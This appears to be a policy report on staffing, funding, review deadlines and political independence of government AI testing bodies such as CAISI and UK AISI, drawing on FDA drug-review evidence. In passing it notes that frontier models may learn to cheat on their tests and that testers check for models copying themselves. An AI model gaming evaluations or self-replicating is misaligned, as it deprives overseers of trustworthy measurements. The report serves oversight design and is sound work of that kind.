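| CAISI | $10 million from Congress in 2026, or about $15 million with the loan; $27 million requested for 2027 | Less than a third of UK AISI's, according to Transformer | 29 of the 34 posts requested |
| UK AISI | £66 million, plus a promised £120 million over an unstated period | No official total | More than 100 |
| AI Office safety unit | No comparable figure | Over 40 (official); 36 or 37 (press) | Most |

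IFP estimates that CAISI could do a minimal version of its job for $26 million a year and all of it for $84 million. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to give CAISI a legal basis, told a hearing in July that CAISI would need closer to $100 million, although his bill provides $20 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

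### Staff numbers in other industries

Another way to judge the size of a testing body is to look at agencies that do similar work. Stein and colleagues estimated how many public employees audit each of the industries they studied. The last column below gives each industry's average score (from 1 to 3) on the study's factors.

| Industry | Estimated US public audit staff | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
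| Aviation | About 1,800 | 2.43 |
| Medical devices | About 1,200 | 2.29 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | About 40 | 2.66 |
| Radio devices | About 8 | 1.43 |

They then scaled such numbers to the AI industry and concluded that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditors. They call this a first, simplistic estimate and note that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how much auditing it needs.

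The scaling is very rough. Aviation has 45 times as many auditors as nuclear cybersecurity, so the answer depends heavily on which of them AI resembles. The scores don't help, because nuclear cybersecurity has the highest score in the table and almost the fewest staff. It probably needs few staff because the United States has only a few dozen nuclear plant sites, and they change slowly. Frontier AI also has few companies, but each of them releases new models and updates several times a year. A better estimate would therefore start from the number of models and the work each one needs.

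### Counting the testers

Suppose a testing body examines 30 releases a year, including major updates. It tests each one for three risks, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and assigns four testers to each risk for four weeks. A full-time tester works 44 weeks a year after holidays and sickness. All these numbers are assumptions, though 30 releases is not far from the recent workload of CAISI, which did about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about 23 a year.

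The work adds up to:

30 releases × 3 risks × 4 testers × 4 weeks = 1,440 person-weeks

Dividing by 44 gives about 33 full-time testers. With twelve testers per risk, the body needs 4,320 person-weeks, or about 98 testers.

Four testers per risk is probably too few for the deepest tests. Stein and colleagues also estimated, test by test, the staff needed to assess a new model or major update if the risks proved serious. Running standard benchmarks takes one to three people for a week. Expert red-teaming takes 10 to 100 people for a month, and so do tests of what a model might do on its own, such as copying itself. Together, these two kinds of test would need 20 to 200 people for a month per model. Twelve testers on each of three risks makes 36, near the bottom of that range, while four on each makes only 12. At 30 releases a year, the range implies about 55 to 545 full-time testers, counting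 a month as four weeks. This estimate is very uncertain, but even its low end is well above 33.

These totals leave out the people who build new tests. IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the industry. IFP thinks that tests, once built, can run for years without major updates, so the engineers could later move to other work. This seems too optimistic for frontier models, which tend to outgrow their tests or learn to cheat on them. It is safer to assume that a body needs at least one person building tests for every person running them.

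IFP's figures imply a cost of about $454,000 a year for each technical employee. IFP allows about $350,000 for each one, including benefits and shared costs, and adds 10 percent for other overheads. It then adds 10 percent of that total for contractors and 8 percent for computing. The increase that NIST requested for CAISI is close to this, at $472,000 per new post, although IFP based part of its estimate on an earlier NIST budget.

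| | Four testers per risk | Twelve testers per risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers only | 33 people, $15 million | 98 people, $45 million |
| Testers and an equal number building tests | 66 people, $30 million | 196 people, $89 million |

CAISI's 2026 funding would therefore have covered the smallest of these bodies if CAISI had only tested models, but it also works on standards and studies foreign AI. UK AISI's budget is about enough for the largest, but it also pays for grants and research on other subjects. Support staff would add to both totals. IFP allows one for every six to ten technical employees, which means 20 to 33 more people in the largest body.

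The figure for computing may also be too low. Testers who run out of computing power have to stop elicitation early, however large their team is.

A body with enough staff for its average workload would still often be short of them, because releases don't arrive evenly. In the four-tester example, an average of 2.3 models are in testing at any time. Allowing for holidays, 28 of the 33 testers are on duty, just enough for that average. But if releases came at random times, three or more models would be in testing about 40 percent of the time, which would take at least 36 testers.

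The people who build tests can serve as a reserve. If all 66 could run tests, the 56 on duty could handle four models at once, and the chance of having more than four to test at any given time would be under 10%. The reserve only works within a speciality, since an expert on viruses can't cover for an expert on network attacks. It would also fail if managers used it so often that nobody had time to build new tests.

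### Hiring the specialists

Salaries for most of CAISI's proposed technical posts are $143,913 or $169,279 a year. This is decent pay for an ordinary software engineer. In 2024, Stein and colleagues found average salaries of $150,000 to $182,000 for engineers who work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. But a testing body competes for staff with frontier developers, which commonly advertise research salaries above $300,000, plus shares that may be worth more than the salary.

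IFP thinks CAISI needs to pay its scientists at least the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, about $195,000, and its team leaders more. Existing law lets NIST do some of this by using special grades for senior scientists and by hiring some people through the "excepted service", which avoids the usual competitive process. A government designing a new body should write powers like these into the law that creates it, because a large budget is of limited use if the body can't offer competitive salaries.

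The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has recruited slowly, which Dagens PS' *EU blir världens AI-polis* blames largely on the EU's rigid pay scales. According to tportal, the office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and then got an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. That may be a sensible choice for running a unit in Brussels, as long as the staff below know how to test models. The Commission has hired some people who do. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions 27 technology specialists from two rounds of recruitment, and early members of the safety unit who came from Oxford, Google and UK AISI.

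Borrowing staff is quicker than hiring them. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profits can lend their employees to a federal agency, but AI companies cannot. Other agencies can also lend people and keep paying their salaries. IFP regards both arrangements as stopgaps. The lender can recall its staff, and is most likely to do so in an emergency, when the testers need them too.

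Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI should attract talented people for "tours of duty". Many specialists might accept lower pay for two years but not for a career. But if a tester stays for two years and spends the first six months getting a security clearance and learning the methods, the body gets 18 months of useful work for 24 months of salary. It would need about 131 posts to have the equivalent of 98 fully productive testers, and would have to replace half its testers every year. It would also need a core of permanent staff who remember why the tests were designed as they were.

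People on short tours usually go back to industry, so they have a reason not to annoy a future employer. Permanent staff may have worked for a developer before. UK AISI's chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work there on making models behave as intended. Refusing to hire such people would exclude many of those who best understand how to draw out a model's abilities. It makes more sense to require new testers to sell their shares in AI companies and to bar them from testing their former employer's models for a year or two.

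Rules that bar testers from evaluating a former employer's models are hard to follow in a small team. If two of the four people testing for biological risks came from the same developer, half the team could not test that developer's next release. This is another reason to have more than four testers per risk, or at least an agreement to borrow some from an allied country's testing body.

It is hard to tell whether specialists prefer a body with a single job. The theory of career concerns suggests they might, because future employers can more easily see what they achieved. UK AISI makes a similar appeal to recruits. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks and mentions its direct lines to the prime minister's office. A single-purpose body may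 or may not offer such size, money and influence.

CAISI has a narrow focus without much money or influence. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff is widely regarded as some of the best in Washington, so good specialists will join a small, poorly funded body. But ABC News also reports departures, and CAISI lost a new director within days in April. The AI Office's safety unit is a focused team inside a large, broad organisation, and its trouble with hiring seems to come mainly from pay. None of these bodies shows how a focused mandate alone affects staffing. A government could find out fairly cheaply by asking candidates why they turned down its offers.

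A broad regulator should check what kind of people it already employs. Stein and colleagues reproduce figures on how many lawyers US agencies employ and how many people to monitor companies. Monitors make up more than 90 percent of these staff at the FDA and the FAA, but 3 percent at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly brings cases against companies. An AI testing team would probably find it easier to get laboratories, security clearances and suitable promotion rules at an agency like the FDA or the FAA.

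### Paying for it from taxes or fees

Governments can pay for testing from general taxes, charge the industry, or do both. CAISI and UK AISI rely on public money, so developers have no direct control over their budgets. But public budgets are slow, and by the time new money arrives, the models that justified it are out of date. In June 2026, NIST was still waiting for Congress to settle its fiscal 2027 budget while already preparing its request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. IFP notes that the 2027 request for CAISI predates the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

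IFP suggests three quicker sources of funding: moving money within NIST, using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, and letting other agencies buy tests from CAISI. These can pay for computers or a few months of extra testing, but a specialist is unlikely to leave a developer for a post whose funding might disappear in September.

The FDA's experience is the obvious comparison for industry fees. Since 1992, companies applying for approval of a new drug have paid fees that the agency uses to hire reviewers. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) studied whether reviews became faster because the FDA had more staff or because the money came from companies. It found that the number of staff mattered and that the source of the money made little difference. Congress could probably have achieved much of the same speedup by using taxes to pay for the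 reviewers.

The study is encouraging for a testing body that relies on public money, but the fees were introduced together with deadlines for the FDA's reviews, so their effects are hard to separate. A study of approval times also can't show whether reviewers who depend on fees let more dangerous drugs through. And the FDA collects fees from many drug companies, whereas an AI testing body might depend on five companies.

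The FDA can collect fees from drug companies only if Congress keeps its funding for the agency above a set level, so fees can't simply replace taxes. But the law that allows the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. This gives drug companies a regular chance to ask for faster reviews. AI developers with the same arrangement would probably ask for the same thing.

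Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Even the largest body in the example above, at $89 million a year, would cost about $3 million per release, or $18 million a year for each of five developers, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Charging for each test would be a mistake while testing is voluntary, because it would penalise the developers that take part. It could also tempt the testing body to run many quick tests instead of a few thorough ones. An annual charge on every frontier developer, set by law and based on a measure such as revenue, would avoid both problems. Without such a law, a developer could punish the body for an unwelcome finding by leaving. If five developers paid equal shares, the body would then lose a fifth of its fee income. Public money should pay at least for the permanent staff and the people who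 build tests, and fees could pay for the extra testers and computing needed when more models are released.

Testing bodies should be similarly careful about gifts from developers. The Treasury announced that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so the free access is probably harmless. But if a testing body relied on a developer's free credits, the developer could limit how long the testers spent trying to draw out a dangerous ability. The testing agreement should guarantee as much use of the model as the tests require, whoever pays for it.

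## Setting the time allowed for review

The review window is the time a testing body has with a model before release. Even a well-staffed body can miss a dangerous ability if it has only a few days to look for it. In 2026, American politicians and companies proposed windows of two weeks to three months.

### The proposed windows

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a new model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* lists the 90-day window among the president's concerns. The lobbying firm BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Executive Order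 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days.

Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with trusted partners, so officials may have longer before the public gets it. But the order doesn't say how long the partner stage should last, and its wording, "up to 30 days", allows a developer to offer much less.

Senator Warner's AI Risk Management and Security Act had a 45-day window. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). We therefore don't know how many senators would have accepted 45 days.

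Other proposals also differ on what happens if the testers don't finish in time. The table draws on the order, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), MeriTalk, and Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).

| Proposal | Time for testing | If the tests are unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No published rule, and taking part is voluntary |
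| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | At least 21 days before release | The developer can release the model |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer can release the model |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | No fixed period | No release until an independent audit confirms the safeguards |

### How long testers have actually had

Most of these windows are longer than the time outside testers have been getting. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected figures on testing time from developers' system cards and testers' own reports. The testers include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

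| Model | Tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | 7 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The number of days is a crude measure of how much testing a review allows, because ten people can do more in a week than two can in three weeks. Microsoft had more than 70 experts attacking versions of GPT-5 over several weeks, though it is not an independent tester because it is a large investor in OpenAI.

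Testing also has to end early enough for the developer to act on the results. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later, on 7 August. That may be enough time to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

A short review can be reasonable if the testers already know the model's predecessor well. METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create certain serious risks, such as a model that copies itself and spreads. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore mostly had to check whether the new model was an incremental improvement, and it concluded that it was. METR's measurements were still imprecise. It estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 162 minutes, but the true figure could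 have been from 75 to 350 minutes.

Under a voluntary scheme, a longer review window is also of little use if the developer can skip the review. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

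### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The best evidence on review deadlines comes from drug regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines. The agency's original goal was to decide on 90 percent of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months. Priority applications were for drugs that promised a significant improvement. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the FDA moved towards a goal of 10 months for ordinary applications.

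The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug or by telling the company what is missing from its application. But a company that is refused will usually come back with more evidence and more complaints, and if the FDA misses its deadlines, it has to explain this when Congress next renews the law. Officials who still have questions on the last day may therefore be tempted to approve the drug.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs of this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and counted the problems that appeared once patients were taking them.

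| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because few drugs had such problems. The last outcome is a weak measure of safety, because companies also stop selling a tablet or an injection for commercial reasons.

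In a letter to the same journal, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple of the FDA argued that the study's data contained errors and said they could not reproduce its findings with the agency's records. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and still found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. But so few drugs were withdrawn that reclassifying a handful can change the estimates a lot, so the original odds ratios are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

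Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take reviewers right up to the deadline and would have caused more problems however long the review took. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult too. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those drugs should have raised the comparison group's rate of problems.

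In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall (2012) again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that these problems may arise because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review, when officials should be settling the remaining doubts.

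Even so, the user-fee law as a whole may have been very good for patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted the years of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their figure was about 56,000 years, which they called an extreme upper bound.

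Philipson and his colleagues estimated the benefits indirectly. They first estimated the economic gain to patients and companies, between $14 billion and $31 billion, and then converted it into years of life at what works out to $100,000 each, so a drug company's extra profit counts as a health gain. They also had to assume how much of the faster approval was due to the law.

These results are compatible with Carpenter's. The law gave the FDA more reviewers as well as deadlines, and a country can gain from faster reviews overall even if the rush before the deadline does some harm. A government might get most of the gain by paying for more reviewers, and avoid some of the harm by being more flexible about the last few weeks.

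The rush could be worse in AI testing, because FDA reviewers mainly examine evidence that the company has already produced, while AI testers have to produce much of it themselves. When testers run short of time, they are likely to cut the late, difficult parts, such as trying new ways to get a model to show an ability or reading transcripts for signs of cheating. A rushed test can therefore give officials a false reason to approve a model. But an AI developer can often withdraw or repair a model faster than a drug company can recover pills from thousands of pharmacies.

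An AI testing body could study its own deadlines much sooner than the FDA could. A second team could retest some models whose reviews ended in the last few days before the deadline and some whose reviews ended early, with the same generous amount of time for each. If the team found that the original reviews had missed more abilities in the first group, the deadline would be a likely cause.

### How a queue uses up the window

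A testing body usually has more than one model to test, so a model may spend much of its review window waiting. Suppose models arrive at random and one team tests them in order of arrival. Reviews take 10 days on average, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than the average and a few are much longer.

If the team is busy for a fraction b of the time, the average number of days between a model's arrival and the end of its review is

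10 / (1 − b)

A team that is busy 70 percent of the time takes 33 days on average, and one that is busy 90 percent of the time takes 100, even though it handles only about 33 models a year rather than 26. A busier team has fewer idle days in which to catch up after a long review or a burst of releases.

The same assumptions give the share of models that would miss each of the proposed windows.

| Window | No waiting | Team busy 70% of the time | Team busy 90% of the time |
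| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 25% | 66% | 87% |
| 21 days | 12% | 53% | 81% |
| 30 days | 5% | 41% | 74% |
| 45 days | 1% | 26% | 64% |
| 90 days | Almost none | 7% | 41% |

A testing team that is busy 70 percent of the time does as well with a 30-day window as a team that is busy 90 percent of the time does with a 90-day window. The debate in Washington over whether to allow 30 or 90 days was therefore partly about staffing. A government that wants quick reviews has to pay for testers who are sometimes idle, which is hard to defend in a budget hearing.

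A larger body can keep its testers busier without making developers wait as long. If two teams share one queue and each is still busy 90 percent of the time, the average time falls from 100 days to about 53. With four teams, it falls to about 30. The average falls because a model has to wait only when all the teams are occupied. If the government instead put two teams in separate agencies and sent half the models to each, both agencies would still average 100 days.

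A broad regulator has far more employees than a new testing body, but the extra employees speed up review only if they can test models. A bank examiner can't take over a cyber test when the AI team is overloaded. A regulator with 5,000 employees and one AI team will therefore be slower than a single-purpose body with four AI teams.

Dividing testers by specialty also delays reviews within a testing body. If every model needs both a biology test and a hacking test, and separate teams with separate queues run them, the developer has to wait for the slower queue. Training some testers in both subjects would shorten the wait.

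These figures depend on assumptions about how long reviews take and when models arrive. If every review took exactly 10 days, the team that was busy 90 percent of the time would need about 55 days on average instead of 100. But developers often release models in response to each other, so models may arrive in tighter clusters than they would at random, which would lengthen the wait.

Few developers would wait 100 days, and testers would probably shorten the reviews to keep up. Outsiders would see that the testing body met all its deadlines but might not notice that it was testing less. The body should therefore report how many person-days it spent on each model and which planned tests it dropped, as well as whether it finished on time.

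### Ways to make better use of the time

Testers can start before the model is finished. SecureBio examined two early versions of GPT-5.5, and METR worked with more than one version of GPT-5. If testers have already built tools and prompts suited to the model, they can spend the final review period checking what has changed.

Developers may have good reasons to resist giving testers early versions of a model. They would be showing their plans to outsiders sooner, and they might abandon the version that testers had spent weeks on. Testers would still need at least a few days with the version the public will get, because late training can add abilities and the developer may not finish its filters until just before launch.

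UK AISI also lists events after release that should lead to more testing. A developer might connect the model to web search, let it read much longer documents or allow customers to fine-tune it, and outsiders might find a new way to draw out its abilities. A testing body that knows it can retest a model after such events doesn't have to test for every possible future use before launch.

Testing low-risk models less would also save time. If two-thirds of the models sent to the single team that is busy 90 percent of the time were minor updates needing only 3 days on average, the team would be busy 48 percent of the time. It would finish with a major new model in about 17 days on average instead of 100, even without moving major models ahead in the queue.

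This works only if somebody can tell which updates are minor. Developers have an incentive to describe every update as minor, as Boeing did with the flight-control software on the 737 MAX. It would be safer for the testing body to run a short, standard set of tests on every model and decide for itself which ones need a full review. It should also fully review a random sample of the updates that seem minor, to learn how often the short tests miss something.

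Testers could also get more time when they have a specific reason. The American AI Security Act would allow a 30-day extension. For the team that is busy 70 percent of the time, a 60-day window would cut missed deadlines from 41 percent to 17 percent. But if the testing body can extend any review it likes, developers will have to plan for 60 days every time.

The law could limit extensions to a few cases, for instance when testers find a worrying result that they can't yet interpret, or when the developer changes the model during the review. The FDA can similarly extend a deadline by three months if a company makes a major addition to its application late in the process. A backlog should not justify an extension, because developers would then have to wait longer when the testing body planned poorly.

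The review period should also start only when testers have the access they need. Otherwise a developer could provide a faulty connection on the first day, fix it two weeks later and still launch on schedule. King & Spalding advises developers to prepare to transfer sensitive files securely if Warner's Secure AI Development Act becomes law. Testers could ask for a trial run of that transfer before the review period starts.

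### What happens when time runs out

Sometimes the testers will still not have finished. The law then has to let the developer release the model or make it wait.

American drug law has used both rules. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock each time, until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. If she had been less persistent, the drug would have gone on sale automatically. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval.

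Allowing release by default when the deadline passes without a decision protects developers from a slow or understaffed agency. It also gives a developer a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly, and a government that dislikes regulation could clear every model by not hiring testers. If the developer must wait for a decision, it has a reason to cooperate and even to lobby for a bigger testing budget. But the agency has less reason to hurry, and a hostile official could block a model indefinitely without having to justify a refusal.

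Warner's Secure AI Development Act would let a developer release its model after giving the NSA 21 days of access, even if the agency had not finished its review. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer that failed to give access on time would face a daily fine for as long as the model was available without the NSA's security guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so delays at the NSA could make the fine much larger. The developer could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning from the attorney general.

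A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of AI models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to start its evaluations. If the department started late, developers might have to hold back safe models while it was still hiring. Such a rule should take effect only once the testing body has shown that it can finish reviews on time.

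Having no rule on review time also causes problems, because developers can plan for a strict deadline much more easily than for a decision left to an official's discretion. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6, neither developer had a published deadline to plan around. De Mooy argues that a proper review process needs "bounded timelines".

The better default depends on how much harm further testing could prevent. Suppose that holding a model back for another month costs its developer and users $100 million, and that releasing it with a hidden dangerous ability would cause $10 billion of harm. The extra month is worth the cost if it has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing that harm. The chance is probably lower for a minor update to a well-understood model, but it could be much higher if early tests have shown that a model gives unusually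 good advice about viruses.

The law could therefore make the default depend on early results. Halfway through the review period, the testing body would compare its results with thresholds it had set before the review began. If no result came close to a threshold, the developer could release the model when the period ended, even if some tests were unfinished. If a result did come close, the developer would have to wait up to 30 more days for a named official to decide and give written reasons. Testers might exaggerate early results to get more time, so the body should publish how often it holds models back and how often the extra tests confirm the concern.

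The rule should be stricter for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, because the developer can't take them back. By default, the developer should wait to release it until the testers have finished. If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, testers can continue after launch and the developer can switch it off if they find a problem. Switching it off is a poor remedy if the model has already helped someone make a virus, but it would limit the harm from many other dangers.

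## Protecting the findings from companies and politicians

A testing body with good staff and enough time can still fail if someone more powerful stops it from reporting its findings. A developer might refuse to share its next model, or a minister might dismiss the head of the body. Rules that protect testers from one of these threats often do little about the other.

### Pressure from companies and from politicians

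Private evaluators have less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using those evaluators. Public testers in a voluntary scheme have much the same problem, as UK AISI reportedly found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

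Politicians control the testing body's budget, its leadership and usually whether it can publish. Some of this control is legitimate, because voters elect politicians, not testers, to decide whether a danger justifies delaying a model. But politicians should not be able to change or hide the measurements behind that decision.

Companies often pressure an agency through politicians, but the two don't always want the same thing. In June 2026, OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI while the White House was restricting it.

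A small body is probably more vulnerable to politicians than to companies. If a developer withdraws, the body loses access only to that developer's models, and a law can compel access, as the EU's does. A hostile government can remove the body's director, cut its funding and suppress its publications at once, and may also control whether anyone enforces the laws meant to protect it.

A broad regulator has more ways to resist pressure than a single-purpose body, because ministers need its help with other subjects and other industries may defend it. But its leaders could agree to drop an AI finding in exchange for a larger budget or support on another issue. Outsiders might never find out, whereas they would more easily notice if a body that only tests AI published nothing.

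### What happened to CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became CAISI's director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He no longer had the obvious financial conflict, so officials seem to have objected to Anthropic itself.

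The White House gave the instruction to take CAISI's three new testing agreements off the Commerce Department's website in May, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

The same story reports that in June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, so the instruction may not have been an attempt to hide bad results. Whatever the motive, the public loses access to the reports. The main part of the order, the testing framework, was ready by the start of August, but AP found in November that CAISI still wasn't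 publishing.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. He was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Fall's reasons are unclear, so his departure is weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

According to AP, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Senator Warner and four colleagues sent a letter that month, but it was about the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that they wanted an unclassified explanation within 30 days and argued that the process needed to be backed by a law.

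On 29 September President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the unit's third name in three years.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage CAISI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November AP reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

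AP relied on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not respond to its specific questions. The Information relied on a White House official and a senior Commerce official. The two reports had different kinds of sources, which makes it likely that the White House was taking more control of CAISI, though the exact arrangement is uncertain.

Some people think being closer to the White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since CAISI had little influence on the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 when it was further away. A testing body can also be close to its country's leaders and keep publishing. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and UK AISI still publishes often.

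Cairncross, one of the two officials who would supervise CAISI's staff, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. A safer arrangement would let testers brief the White House as often as it liked, but only after they had written up their findings and sent a copy to the relevant congressional committees.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House has also kept secret its framework for testing models' hacking abilities, including the metrics and the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, August 2026).

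Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether a company took part, according to CBS News. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and that the process was "productive". A company could keep quiet about a bad review, or skip the review and let its customers assume that it had passed.

The secrecy may also help the largest companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that these companies have seen the framework, while the White House largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. Established developers can therefore prepare for the rules, which gives them an advantage over their rivals even if officials had only security in mind.

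A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes allegations that the framework could hide corruption. Outsiders cannot confirm or rule this out without the documents, so the secrecy also hurts officials who have done nothing wrong.

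Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Freedom of information law may eventually force the release of some of them, but a lawsuit is far too slow for someone who wants to know about a model launching next week.

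### Money, staff, data and allies

American lawyers have usually judged an agency's independence by whether the president can fire its leaders at will. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that this is too narrow if the aim is to prevent capture. An industry can lobby the members of Congress who set an agency's budget, and a rule about dismissals does nothing to stop that. She recommends looking at several other features as well:

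- **Funding.** If an agency has to ask for its money every year, politicians can punish it every year.
- **Staffing.** Job requirements and limits on moving to the industry can make officials less dependent on the companies they oversee.
- **Data.** An agency that can collect and publish its own information doesn't have to rely on what companies tell it, and the public can see what it found.
- **Allies.** Other agencies, state officials and organised groups can defend an agency or take over cases that it drops.

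The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had several members whom the president could not dismiss at will, but its staff fell from nearly 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. The law also requires it to consult a manufacturer before publishing most information about that manufacturer's products. A similar rule for AI would let a developer delay publication of a finding until after the model's launch by disputing it.

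Later events suggest that how well Barkow's features protect an agency also depends on who runs it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for funding each year. In February 2025 its acting director told staff to stop most of their work and requested no money from the Federal Reserve for the next quarter. If Congress funds a testing body through a fee on developers, the law should make the payments automatic so that the body's director can't refuse them.

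### How reputation gives an agency power

The FDA is powerful even though the president can fire its commissioner at any time. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) traces much of that power to the agency's reputation among doctors, scientists, companies, Congress and the public. The FDA's handling of thalidomide led many people to see it as their protector. Congress then gave it authority that it used to shape how companies everywhere test drugs.

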